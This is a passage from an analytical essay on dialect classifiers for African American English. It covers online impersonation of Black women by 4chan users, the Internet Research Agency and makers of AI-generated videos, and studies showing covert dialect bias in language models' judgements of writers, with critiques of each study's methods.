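The hoax fooled some people with large audiences. Fox News presenters read out the tweets as genuine feminist opinion, and Monacelli reports in the *Dallas Weekly* that the story reached Tucker Carlson. Hudson didn't think it fooled most of the people she followed. In her view, anyone who believed it already had a low opinion of feminists, Black women or both. Twitter's support staff told Hudson they were unable to act, so the women who exposed the hoax had to do the work themselves.

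A less obvious harm was that real Black women now had to prove they weren't fakes. Crockett quotes a 4chan commenter who welcomed the "witch hunt", claiming that people would now treat any account as fake unless it seemed to belong to a college-educated white woman. Judging accounts by their grammar makes this worse, because a Black woman who grew up with little AAE, or who uses a regional form that other speakers don't recognise, could fail the test that exposed the impostors.

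The TwitterAAE model could not have applied that test because it ignores word order. The word *be* affects the score in the same way whether or not the writer uses it correctly. A fake tweet's score depends on its vocabulary, so a clumsy imitation full of the right slang could score higher than a convincing one in plain words.

### The Internet Research Agency's Black personas

Some impersonators were professionals employed by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in 2019, found that the Russian government had tasked and supported the IRA's operation, and that the operation targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. More than 66% of the IRA's Facebook advertisements contained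 a term related to race, and 96% of its YouTube content concerned racial issues and police brutality. One of its Facebook pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements.

Advertisements were a small part of the IRA's work. It bought nearly 3,400 of them on Facebook and Instagram, but published over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. A former employee told a Russian news outlet that staff had to read tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans wrote online. Staff who wanted to move to the better-paid Facebook department also had to pass a test of their English and their grasp of American politics.

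In *Black trolls matter*, Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022) compared the engagement that Black and other personas received on Twitter. Three coders reviewed the names, profile descriptions and five random tweets of each of 218 IRA accounts that an earlier typology had put into a single left-wing category, and classed 107 as presenting themselves as Black. Those 107 accounts received about 22.7 million likes, retweets and replies, compared with 4.6 million for the other 111 and 25 million for about 400 conservative personas. The Black personas had posted only slightly over a third as many tweets as the conservative ones, so they got roughly two and a half times as many reactions per tweet.

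IRA accounts supplied under 1% of the retweets and replies that the Black personas received, so nearly all of this attention came from outside the agency. But Freelon and colleagues warn that their figures don't show the race of the people who reacted. Inferring their race from the personas they reacted to would be the same kind of mistake as inferring an author's race from dialect.

Garg and colleagues' word "defame" fits the IRA accounts less well than the 4chan ones. The 4chan users wanted Black feminists to look ridiculous to everyone else, while the IRA mostly wanted Black Americans to trust its personas. It then used that trust to discourage them from voting. Researchers who examined the data for the Senate Intelligence Committee found messages such as "Our Votes Don't Matter" in groups aimed at Black audiences. Counts of likes and shares don't show whether anyone stayed home as a result.

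The deception also reached people offline. The IRA, under the page name "BlackFist", paid a Black activist roughly $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park. It used another page, "Black4Black", to ask Black-led businesses in Cleveland for personal information in return for free promotion.

The committee relied largely on the social media companies to identify the accounts and acknowledged that nobody knew the full extent of the operation. In November 2017, more than three years after #YourSlipIsShowing, the House Intelligence Committee published 2,752 screen names that Twitter had supplied.

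In 2016, 4chan users discussed hijacking a conversation about Black Americans moving abroad, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook, a collection of case studies. Some suggested posing as Black users and discouraging Black people from voting for Hillary Clinton, but interest seems to have faded.

### AI-generated Black women

Generative AI can imitate faces and voices in addition to written language. When the US government shutdown threatened SNAP food benefits in autumn 2025, people used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make clips of invented recipients. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that most showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits. Several drew millions of views within days.

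On 31 October, Fox News reported that SNAP recipients were threatening to "ransack" shops, relying on AI-generated videos. One of the fake women talked about her "seven baby daddies", according to Black Enterprise's *Fake News! Fox News Falls For Racist AI Video Of Black Woman* (2025). CNN journalist Andrew Kaczynski drew attention to the headline. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints* describes how Fox then rewrote the article as a story about AI videos going viral. Many of the videos were recognisable as fake because the speech didn't match the picture.

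The people who made the clips are mostly anonymous, and their motives are unclear. The harm resembles that of the 2014 hoax, because the clips attached an old stereotype about benefit fraud to Black women. Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, notes that 37% of SNAP's 42 million recipients are white. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* warned that such videos could influence public policy. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

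Other fakes were made for money. In March 2026 the BBC and Riddance, a publication about AI, reported on sexualised AI-generated Black women on Instagram and TikTok. The investigation found over 100 such accounts, run from 34 countries, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). AfroTech adds that 60 of them linked to paid explicit content on other sites. The videos carried no AI label, apparently breaking both platforms' rules, and critics objected to their racial tropes and language. The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation* reports that TikTok banned 20 accounts after the BBC contacted it.

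Some fakes also imitate particular people. Black Enterprise reported in June 2026 on an investigation by Glamour UK into AI influencers modelled on Black women, often without the women's knowledge or permission. According to Hill (2026), in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, TikTok and Instagram were taking steps to remove them. These fakes can harm an identifiable woman, who loses control of her likeness, as well as the group she belongs to.

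### Crediting the fakes to Black users

None of the published investigations into these cases mentions a dialect classifier. There seems to be no documented case of anyone using one to impersonate Black people, or to find Black users to deceive or watch. There also seems to be no documented case of a study or platform using one and attributing known fakes to Black users. The harms a classifier could add are therefore still hypothetical.

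The most likely problem is misattribution in research. Fake accounts have already misled researchers who weren't using dialect scores. Kate Starbird and colleagues at the University of Washington had studied how Twitter users argued about racial justice and Black Lives Matter. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, they could clearly distinguish the Russian effort from the rest of the conversation only when they went back to their data after Twitter released nearly 10 million tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts.

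A dialect score would not have helped them, and it could have turned the fakes into a false finding about Black users. Suppose that a share $f$ of the AAE-aligned tweets under a hashtag are fake, that a share $q$ of the fakes are abusive, and that a share $r$ of the genuine tweets are. The researcher will measure an abuse rate of

$$r + f(q - r)$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AAE-aligned tweets under a hashtag are fake, and 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine tweets are abusive. The measured rate of abuse is then 10.5%. If 5% of the other tweets under the hashtag are also abusive, Black users are no more abusive than everyone else, but the researcher will report that they are about twice as abusive.

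Unlike random mislabelling, these errors can create a racial gap, because the impostors write abuse so that readers will blame Black people for it. The effect depends on how the researcher collects the tweets. A few hundred fake accounts would make almost no difference to a random sample of American tweets, but they could write much of what appears under a hashtag they started.

The TwitterAAE model's training data probably contains few IRA tweets, because it dates from 2013 and the IRA's substantial activity in English began in 2014. Operation: Lollipop may already have been running, but a few hundred accounts would hardly affect a model trained on tweets from 2.8 million users. The risk comes when researchers apply the trained model to new tweets, which may include some from the IRA. Running the model on the tweets of the 107 Black personas would show how often it classifies them as AAE,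 but nobody seems to have published that test.

Fake accounts cause a different problem in moderation. Garg and colleagues object that every method they reviewed for reducing racial bias assumes that the same words are equally toxic whoever writes them. Trolls borrow terms that are friendly among Black writers and use them to mock. Leniency towards AAE-aligned posts therefore also benefits a troll posing as a Black woman, while strictness punishes real Black users for the vocabulary that the troll has borrowed. A dialect score can't separate the troll from those users, since both may have written the same words.

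Garg and colleagues suggest taking the user's background into account. This would help with a user who openly presents as white and writes mock AAE, but much less with a determined impostor, who can fake a background too. The 4chan accounts used photos of Black women, and Freelon and colleagues could recognise the IRA's Black personas from their names and profiles because the IRA had designed them to look Black. Identifying the fakes mostly took knowledge that an outside researcher doesn't have, such as the platforms' account records or Hudson's familiarity with her community. Checking backgrounds would also mean collecting more information about everyone who writes AAE, nearly all of whom are real people.

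### Better imitations

An impostor could also, in principle, use a dialect classifier to check whether a draft resembled AAE. The check would be unreliable if the classifier, like the TwitterAAE model, could not detect a misused habitual *be*. Language models can now write in AAE, as Kim and colleagues had one do for their test of image filters. An impostor who wants a more convincing imitation would probably use one, so a classifier adds little here.

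### Choosing whom to target or watch

Using a classifier to select real people is a more serious misuse, because it needs much less accuracy than a fair audit does. In the earlier example of 1,000 authors, only 54 of the 145 flagged authors were Black, but a random 145 would have included about 13. Someone sending false voting information to Black users could therefore reach about four times as many of them with the same number of messages, and would lose almost nothing by messaging the wrong people.

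Facebook told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the Internet Research Agency's ad targeting was "relatively rudimentary" and relied on broad locations and interests. The researchers who advised the committee counted 1,673 instances of targeting by location, 342 of them in areas with significant African American populations. This is the same idea as using a neighbourhood's census figures to guess a resident's race. This method misses Black people who live in mostly white areas. A dialect classifier could find some of them from their posts alone, even if they had never mentioned their race.

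Surveillance doesn't require deception. Crockett argues that stalking Black women online was accepted practice well before the hoax. She cites a 2010 article by Joel Johnson, a white writer, who described following a Black woman he didn't know on Twitter and encouraged readers to do the same. The 4chan users also watched Black women's conversations before imitating them. Crockett places this in a much longer history, in which American policing grew partly out of slave patrols. A classifier could produce a list of thousands of women to follow, where Johnson had to find one by himself.

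People whom such a list correctly identified as Black would lose the choice of whether to disclose their race, and people it misidentified would attract attention meant for someone else. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's text models worked better on women and younger users, so someone monitoring accounts with similar tools would probably find young women most easily. Some people might respond by writing less AAE in public or by posting less.

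### The impersonators managed without one

An obvious objection to Garg and colleagues is that impersonators have never needed a classifier. The 4chan users imitated what they had read, the IRA told its staff to study comments, and the people behind the SNAP videos used a general-purpose video generator. The IRA could have used the TwitterAAE model, which came out in 2016, because its accounts were still posting in 2018, but nothing suggests that its staff did.

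This is a good reply to anyone who blames classifiers for the impersonation itself, but it is less convincing about targeting. The IRA reached Black audiences without a classifier partly because Facebook let advertisers choose places and interests, and because many users followed its pages voluntarily. A government or harassment group that wanted a list of individuals would have neither advantage, and a dialect score might be the easiest substitute. No such case has come to light, but this is only mildly reassuring because people who compile such lists rarely publish their methods.

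The reply doesn't address misattribution, because in those cases an honest researcher or moderator is using the classifier and the impostor only has to post. People make this mistake without software too, as Fox News did in 2014 and again in 2025. But critics could check those stories against particular tweets and videos, and Fox rewrote the 2025 story within days. A percentage calculated from 100,000 scored tweets is much harder to check, so the researcher has to look for fakes before publishing it.

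## Language models that judge writers by their dialect

Researchers have found that language models judge writers by their dialect even when nobody has mentioned race or asked for a dialect score. A dialect classifier, by contrast, has no effect until somebody runs it and acts on the scores. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people make similar judgements about strangers, as telephone experiments with landlords showed in the 1990s.

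### Landlords on the telephone

John Baugh, an African American linguist who grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak AAE, Chicano English and SAE. His own attempts to rent an apartment near San Francisco led him to test how landlords reacted to each. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes how he called landlords who had advertised apartments in local newspapers. He called each one three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart. Every call opened with the same sentence, but he used a different name and return number for each dialect.

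The last three columns of the table show the percentage of calls that led to an appointment to view the apartment.

| Area | Black residents (%) | White residents (%) | AAE | Chicano English | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 42.9 | 31.7 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 57.6 |
| Oakland | 43.9 | 32.5 | 72.0 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| San Francisco | 10.9 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| Palo Alto | 2.9 | 84.9 | 48.3 | 31.9 | 63.1 |
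| Woodside | 0.3 | 94.7 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 70.1 |

In Woodside, the percentages work out to about 25 appointments from 87 calls in AAE and 61 from 87 in SAE. (The paper lists 87 as the total number of calls there, but the percentages give whole numbers of appointments only if Baugh made 87 calls in each dialect.) In East Palo Alto, Baugh got more appointments using AAE than SAE, so the landlords' reactions depended on the area as well as the voice.

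Baugh was Black on every call, and only his speech changed. When the researchers played recordings of him to 421 Stanford students, 84% of the answers identified the AAE version as a Black man, and 86% identified the SAE version as a white man. Landlords who heard him speak SAE probably also thought he was white. This strongly supports the treatment inference, because his chances of getting an appointment varied with the race people thought he was, whether or not they were right. Baugh calls this kind of judgement linguistic profiling, according to Chowdhury Abdullah, a researcher who has since tested language models for it. Smith (2026) interviewed Abdullah in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*.

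One man made all the calls and knew which dialect he was using, so he may have unintentionally sounded friendlier in one than in another. The study's claim that a single word is enough to identify a dialect is also weaker for AAE than for the other two. In another test, 50 white students in Delaware heard only the word "hello" and identified the dialect correctly 72% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They identified only 46% of the AAE recordings correctly and mistook another 42% for SAE.

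*Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets* (Massey and Lundy, 2001) compared six kinds of caller in Philadelphia, made up of men and women who spoke white middle-class English, standard English with a Black accent, or AAE. Students made 474 calls about 79 apartments. The university's press release in Penn Today, *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals*, reports that agents raised credit as a possible problem with 3% of white men, 10% of Black men, 21% of Black women with only the accent and 23% of Black women who spoke AAE. It also says Black women's risk was about 16 times that of white men, but these percentages imply seven or eight times.

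The accent alone therefore made a large difference, at least for women, and AAE grammar added little to it where credit was concerned. Callers who spoke AAE had less access to apartments than those who had only the accent. Massey (2000) also reports, in an article for the Population Reference Bureau, that Black women in the class heard remarks hinting at sexual promiscuity, drug use and welfare, which suggests agents were applying stereotypes about race and not just reacting to grammar.

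In this audit, Black students read the Black scripts and white students read the white ones, so the caller's race changed along with the dialect. The results also apply only partly to writing, because a Black applicant with an accent and standard grammar can send an e-mail with no trace of AAE or the accent.

### Matched guise probing

Baugh's calls resemble the matched guise experiments that linguists have run since the 1960s, in which people hear the same message in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Their version, matched guise probing, is meant to measure covert dialect bias, meaning worse judgements of people who use a dialect when the prompt never mentions race.

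They started with 2,019 AAE tweets and a translation of each into SAE. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word. Because small changes to a prompt can shift these probabilities, they repeated this with several wordings.

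For an adjective $x$ and a prompt $v$, the association score is

$$q(x; v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{P(x \mid v(t_s^i))}$$

Here $t_a^i$ is the $i$-th AAE tweet, $t_s^i$ is its translation, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after one AAE tweet and 0.1% after its translation. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If "lazy" is equally probable after both versions of a second tweet, that pair contributes 0, and the average over the two pairs is about 0.35. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the opposite. Because the score is relative, "lazy" could score high even if the model gave it a low probability after every tweet.

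Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on AAE-aligned and white-aligned tweets that were not translations of each other. They averaged an adjective's probability over all the tweets in each group, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. This version mixes dialect with topic, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things. They included it because an employer who screens applicants' posts would see differences in both. The researchers found that the two versions gave consistent results overall, and the main results average them.

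They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three surveys published in 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students chose from a list the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. A later study repeated the survey in 2012. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The students had also chosen some positive words, such as "musical" and "religious", where the models had more negative ones, such as "dirty" and "rude". The models' agreement with the human surveys was strongest for 1933 and close to chance for 2012.

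Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in experiments on people. Their comparison does not establish this, because it shows the direction of the models' bias much more clearly than its size relative to human prejudice. The students described a group that the survey named, and some may have held back what they thought. For the models, the study ranked adjectives by how much more probable each was after AAE than after SAE, which selects the words whose probabilities differ most. A fairer comparison would ask people today to judge whoever wrote the same tweets.

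The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after AAE text than after SAE text, assuming natural logarithms. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest associations with AAE, while cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian had some of the strongest. Among the 65 occupations in the prestige analysis, the association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. Each standard deviation increase in a job's association with AAE corresponded to a drop of about 0.4 points on a prestige scale from 1 to 9.

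Hofmann and colleagues also tested criminal verdicts, giving the models one text as the defendant's statement and no other evidence. The texts were the same tweets as before and had nothing to do with any crime. The models chose conviction over acquittal for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the SAE texts. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the AAE texts and 22.8% of the SAE texts. In the death penalty experiment, the base version of T5 was the only model that didn't follow this pattern.

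One objection is that no court would decide a case from one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues reply that adding other evidence would have made it harder to isolate the effect of dialect, and they oppose using models for such decisions at all. Both points are fair. The experiment shows that dialect can change a verdict when a model has nothing else to go on, but we can't use the gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points to predict what would happen with a full case file. Strong evidence might make dialect irrelevant, though dialect could still change the verdict in a close case.

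### Why human feedback hid only the overt bias

When the researchers named race in the prompt, using "Black" and "White" instead of tweets, the top adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with Black people were all positive, including "brilliant". The adjectives the same two models associated with AAE were all negative.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback, which means that people rated the models' answers and further training made the kinds they preferred more likely. To see what this changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model without that training. Stereotype strength in the table is the average association score of the adjectives that the 1933 students applied to African Americans, minus the average for the other adjectives. Favourability is how positively people rate the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

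| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |

The two overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. With only nine prompts per condition, the test could have missed a moderate change. According to the paper's abstract, human feedback worsened the discrepancy between overt and covert measures, which is true only in the sense that the overt measures improved while the covert ones stayed about the same.

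Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what developers look for. Raters will mark down an answer that calls Black people lazy, and data filters remove much of the openly racist text before training, though they leave in "mock ebonics", parodies of how Black people talk. But raters have nothing to mark down when a model only gives "lazy" a slightly higher probability after a tweet with habitual *be*, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat the two dialects equally. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training one model with such examples and another without.

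They also found that larger models handled AAE better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. The evidence for the largest size class is limited because it contained only GPT-3.5, which was also the only model in that comparison trained with human feedback. Its result therefore can't isolate the effect of size.

### Race, prestige or casual spelling

A model could produce these results without connecting AAE to Black people. The SAE translations remove casual spellings such as *cus* along with the dialect's grammar, so a model that rated all informal writing lower would also seem biased against AAE. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with noisy text and with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text could adequately explain the stereotypes. They also tested eight features separately,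 including habitual *be*, *finna* and *ain't*. Each evoked the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others, and texts with more of the features evoked the stereotypes more strongly.

The jobs that language models associate with AAE are also evidence of racial stereotyping. They include singer and comedian, which fit an American stereotype of Black people as talented entertainers. A bias against bad spelling would not explain that association.

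*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* reports an experiment that Abdullah and his supervisor Rita Orji designed to separate race from prestige. According to Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they created 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties: SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten open-weight models to judge the author as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, to see whether bias changed as the relationship became closer. The models gave over half a million scores for adjectives such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable". The researchers found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

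AAE and SAE differ in both prestige and the race of their typical speakers, so earlier comparisons of the two could not separate these effects. The Nigerian varieties help because speakers of both are mostly Black, but Nigerian Standard English is more prestigious than Pidgin. A model that penalised AAE and Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English would seem to be responding to prestige. If it penalised all three, race would be a more likely explanation, but so would a bias against foreigners, since the design doesn't separate the effect of being Black from that of being Nigerian.

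Speech has the same problem. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. A penalty that Chinese and Nigerian speakers share looks more like prejudice against foreign accents than against Black people. To test for prejudice against Black people, the researchers would need to compare scores for Black and white Americans reading the script.

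Stating the writer's race in the prompt would directly test whether a model uses dialect as a clue to race. If dialect mattered only because it suggested that the writer was Black, it should have almost no effect once the prompt included that information. If AAE still lowered the score as much as before, the model would be penalising the dialect itself. Hofmann and colleagues tested race and dialect in separate prompts, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

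### Comparing two writers side by side

Employers and landlords usually choose between applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether such comparisons make dialect bias worse. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six opposed pairs such as politeness and rudeness. They rated each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other. The researchers ran each test five times and used the most common rating.

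They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated tweets alone, SAE versions generally got higher ratings on positive traits and lower ratings on negative ones. For articulation, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. For example, *d* would be about 0.62 if the SAE version scored one point higher in 33 of every 100 pairs, one point lower in 2 and the same in 65. For determination, *d* was below 0.2.

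Most of the gaps widened when the models rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* increased by about 52% on average, and determination was the only trait without a large gap. The paper also reports the average size of the difference in each pair, ignoring its direction, and this was above zero for every trait. That is weaker evidence of bias, because random variation in a model's ratings would raise this average above zero even if the model favoured neither dialect.

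Kondapally and colleagues argue that rating two texts together is closer to how people would use a model to rank candidates than rating them separately. This is true in one respect, but no employer receives the same cover letter in two dialects. When two texts mean the same thing, the model can compare only their wording. Real applicants also differ in what they say, which could make dialect matter less. The side-by-side results may therefore overstate the bias in an ordinary ranking, although they show that rating texts one at a time can understate it.

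The models also rated the tweet, not its author. A low sophistication rating could be a judgement about casual writing, which is easier to defend than calling the author unintelligent. But an employer who received the rating would probably apply it to the applicant.

### Does naming the dialect help?

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which tweet was in AAE and which was in SAE. In the side-by-side test, these labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. When the models rated each tweet on its own, the labels had mixed effects, and the gaps narrowed for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) likewise found more bias when the prompt called people dialect speakers than when it only showed their dialect.

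Both papers present this as contrary to earlier work, in which models showed little bias when the prompt named a group. They conflict only partly with Hofmann and colleagues, whose overt prompts named a race rather than a dialect. Human feedback may have taught the models to avoid insulting Black people without teaching them to avoid calling a dialect incoherent. A moderator or employer who adds a dialect label in the hope of fairer treatment could increase the bias.

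### Training the gap away

To reduce the bias, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, training it further on a small set of examples. The correct answer for both tweets in each pair was the rating the model had originally given the SAE version. They kept a tenth of the pairs, about 200, for the final test.

The gap narrowed for half of the traits when the model rated each tweet on its own, though the paper gives conflicting lists of them. In the side-by-side test, the gap narrowed for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and widened for the other eight. Prompting the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied between runs.

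Using the SAE ratings as the target is debatable. The researchers chose them because they were less negative, and say they don't regard SAE as the norm. They also warn that making the scores match might be a superficial fix. A model can learn to rate two tweets as equally rude and still associate AAE with rude people when asked in a different way. Human feedback seems to have had a similar effect with race.

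All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But developers can't assume the problem went away by itself, since the 2024 models had also been trained to avoid racist text.

### The same tweets in both experiments

Groenwold and colleagues created the 2,019 pairs in 2020. They selected tweets that the TwitterAAE model, which was trained using neighbourhood census data, scored at 99.9% for AAE, and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite them in SAE. Hofmann and colleagues also took their unmatched tweets from the TwitterAAE data. These experiments therefore rely on that model's classification of AAE.

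Kondapally and colleagues wrongly describe the cut-off as 99.9% confidence that the author wrote in AAE. A tweet can score very high through slang alone, and AAE constructions become rarer among the highest-scoring tweets. The 2,019 tweets are therefore an extreme sample, with the vocabulary of 2013. A model may treat a Black applicant who writes one *ain't* in an otherwise standard message quite differently from the writers of those tweets.

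This limits whose writing the main finding covers, but the finding still holds, because AAE tweets got worse judgements on average than their translations with the same meaning. The problem is less likely to affect Hofmann and colleagues' tests of single features, since linguists had identified those features without the TwitterAAE model.

### Chatbots that adjust to the user

A chatbot responds directly to the writer, unlike a screening tool, which assesses someone who isn't present. If the chatbot associates the writer's dialect with a lack of education or a particular race, it could simplify an explanation, recommend different jobs or take a different tone. The writer would have no other answer to compare it with.

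Kondapally and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal prompts written by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models gave worse answers to prompts in some varieties, which Kondapally and colleagues attribute to limited comprehension of those dialects. They also cite tests by Gupta and colleagues in which language models translated AAE less accurately than SAE.

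These are real disadvantages for people who write AAE, but a chatbot can give a worse answer without guessing who they are. A chatbot that doesn't know the word *finna* will misunderstand a white teenager and a Black grandmother in the same way. Better training on AAE would help both of them, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot that understands the message from giving advice based on a stereotype. Hofmann and colleagues' results on model size suggest that stereotyping can get worse even as comprehension improves.

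Some kinds of answer seem not to depend on dialect. A forum post, *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, describes a small test of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. It put the same questions to the model in AAE and SAE, collected ten answers to each, and had GPT-4o score them for alignment, roughly how well they fit the behaviour people want from an assistant. The scores were nearly identical. This is reassuring about safety in one model, but harmless answers can still differ by dialect in other ways, such as by recommending very different careers.

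A real conversation also contains many clues besides dialect. People mention their names, schools, neighbourhoods and favourite musicians, and Kondapally and colleagues note that decision-makers often have an applicant's name, address or photograph as well. In the survey corpus, the topics people tweeted about also helped predict their race. If a chatbot changes its answer for someone who signs a message "Jamal" and mentions a historically Black college, it is responding to identity, but we can't tell from this whether it also responds to dialect.

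To separate the two, a researcher could write one question in both dialects and sign each version with a name more common among Black Americans, then with one more common among white Americans. Suppose the chatbot recommends a university degree in 60% of its answers to the SAE version and 45% of its answers to the AAE version, whichever name is used. The 15-point gap would then come from dialect. If the rates instead differed between the names but not between the dialects, the gap would come from the name.

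Matched guise probing shows that models associate AAE with stereotypes about Black people, and the moderation experiment with GPT-4o showed that a model can change its decision when told the author's race. Neither shows a chatbot guessing a user's race from dialect and then changing its answer because of that guess. Some adjustment to how a user writes may be welcome, since someone who writes casually may want a casual reply. That is much easier to defend than giving different advice about a loan or a symptom.

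### An inference without a classifier

The TwitterAAE model produces a score that critics can compare with self-reported race, but a general-purpose model that ranks tenants returns only a ranking. A landlord could delete every name and photograph, tell the model to ignore race, and believe that race had played no part, while the model still ranked applicants lower for writing in AAE. Abdullah told Smith that ordinary testing won't catch this kind of bias because it is in the model's probabilities, not in the text it produces. Kondapally and colleagues did find it in models' written ratings, but only because they could compare two versions of each tweet.

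A model that ranks job applicants lower for writing in African American English can do harm even if it is wrong about their race, since a white applicant who writes in the dialect would be ranked lower too. Dialect is a poor predictor of an individual's race, which is a good reason not to label people, but this doesn't protect applicants from being marked down for how they write. They could avoid the penalty by rewriting everything in Standard American English, but that would leave the whole burden of code-switching on them.

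How many people this affects depends mostly on the text the model is given. Formal applications probably contain much less AAE than tweets chosen for a score of 99.9%. The risk is greater when companies use models to analyse chat messages, interview transcripts or applicants' social media posts. Hofmann and colleagues report that some companies already use models to analyse applicants' posts.

Scale also matters. In Baugh's experiment, the dialect that lost him appointments in Woodside helped him in East Palo Alto. If landlords in both places relied on the same model, an applicant who wrote in AAE could get the same low rating everywhere. Orji told Smith that organisations should check how a model treats their users' dialects before releasing it, rather than wait for complaints.

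## Measuring dialect bias without guessing a writer's race

A company can check how its software treats AAE without estimating anyone's race. In their survey of biased toxicity filters, Garg and colleagues recommend using dialect labels from human annotators and bias measures that need no "ground truth" (a set of correct answers) over models that use dialect as a proxy. They make this recommendation in one sentence and don't explain what each alternative can show.

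### The circularity objection

Besides warning about fake accounts, Garg and colleagues object that the TwitterAAE model was trained on Twitter data, as many toxicity classifiers were. They raise the possibility that it may have picked up the same stereotypes as those classifiers, and that people who use it without examining how it produces its scores could worsen bias against non-white speakers.

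The objection is too strong as stated. The 2016 model consists of word probabilities that anyone can inspect, and its training data contained no toxicity labels, so it could not have learned from such labels to treat AAE as offensive. A weaker version of the objection holds because swearing can raise both a tweet's dialect score and its toxicity score.

The objection applies better to language models, which researchers increasingly use as cheap annotators. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in AAE and SAE, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 labeled the AAE versions professional less often, by an average of 77 percentage points. They also all labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 points, though the difference was significant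 for only nine models. Eighteen labeled the AAE versions toxic more often.

An auditor who used such a model to decide which posts are harmless would probably understate a filter's false positive rate, as they would with biased human labels. Comparing the model's labels with a small human-labeled sample may not expose the problem, because if 2% of 500 texts are in AAE, only 10 can reveal it. Anyone who uses a language model to label dialect should also test it first. De Timmerman and colleagues, for example, compare models with human annotators at detecting AAE grammar in interviews.

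### Labels from people who speak AAE

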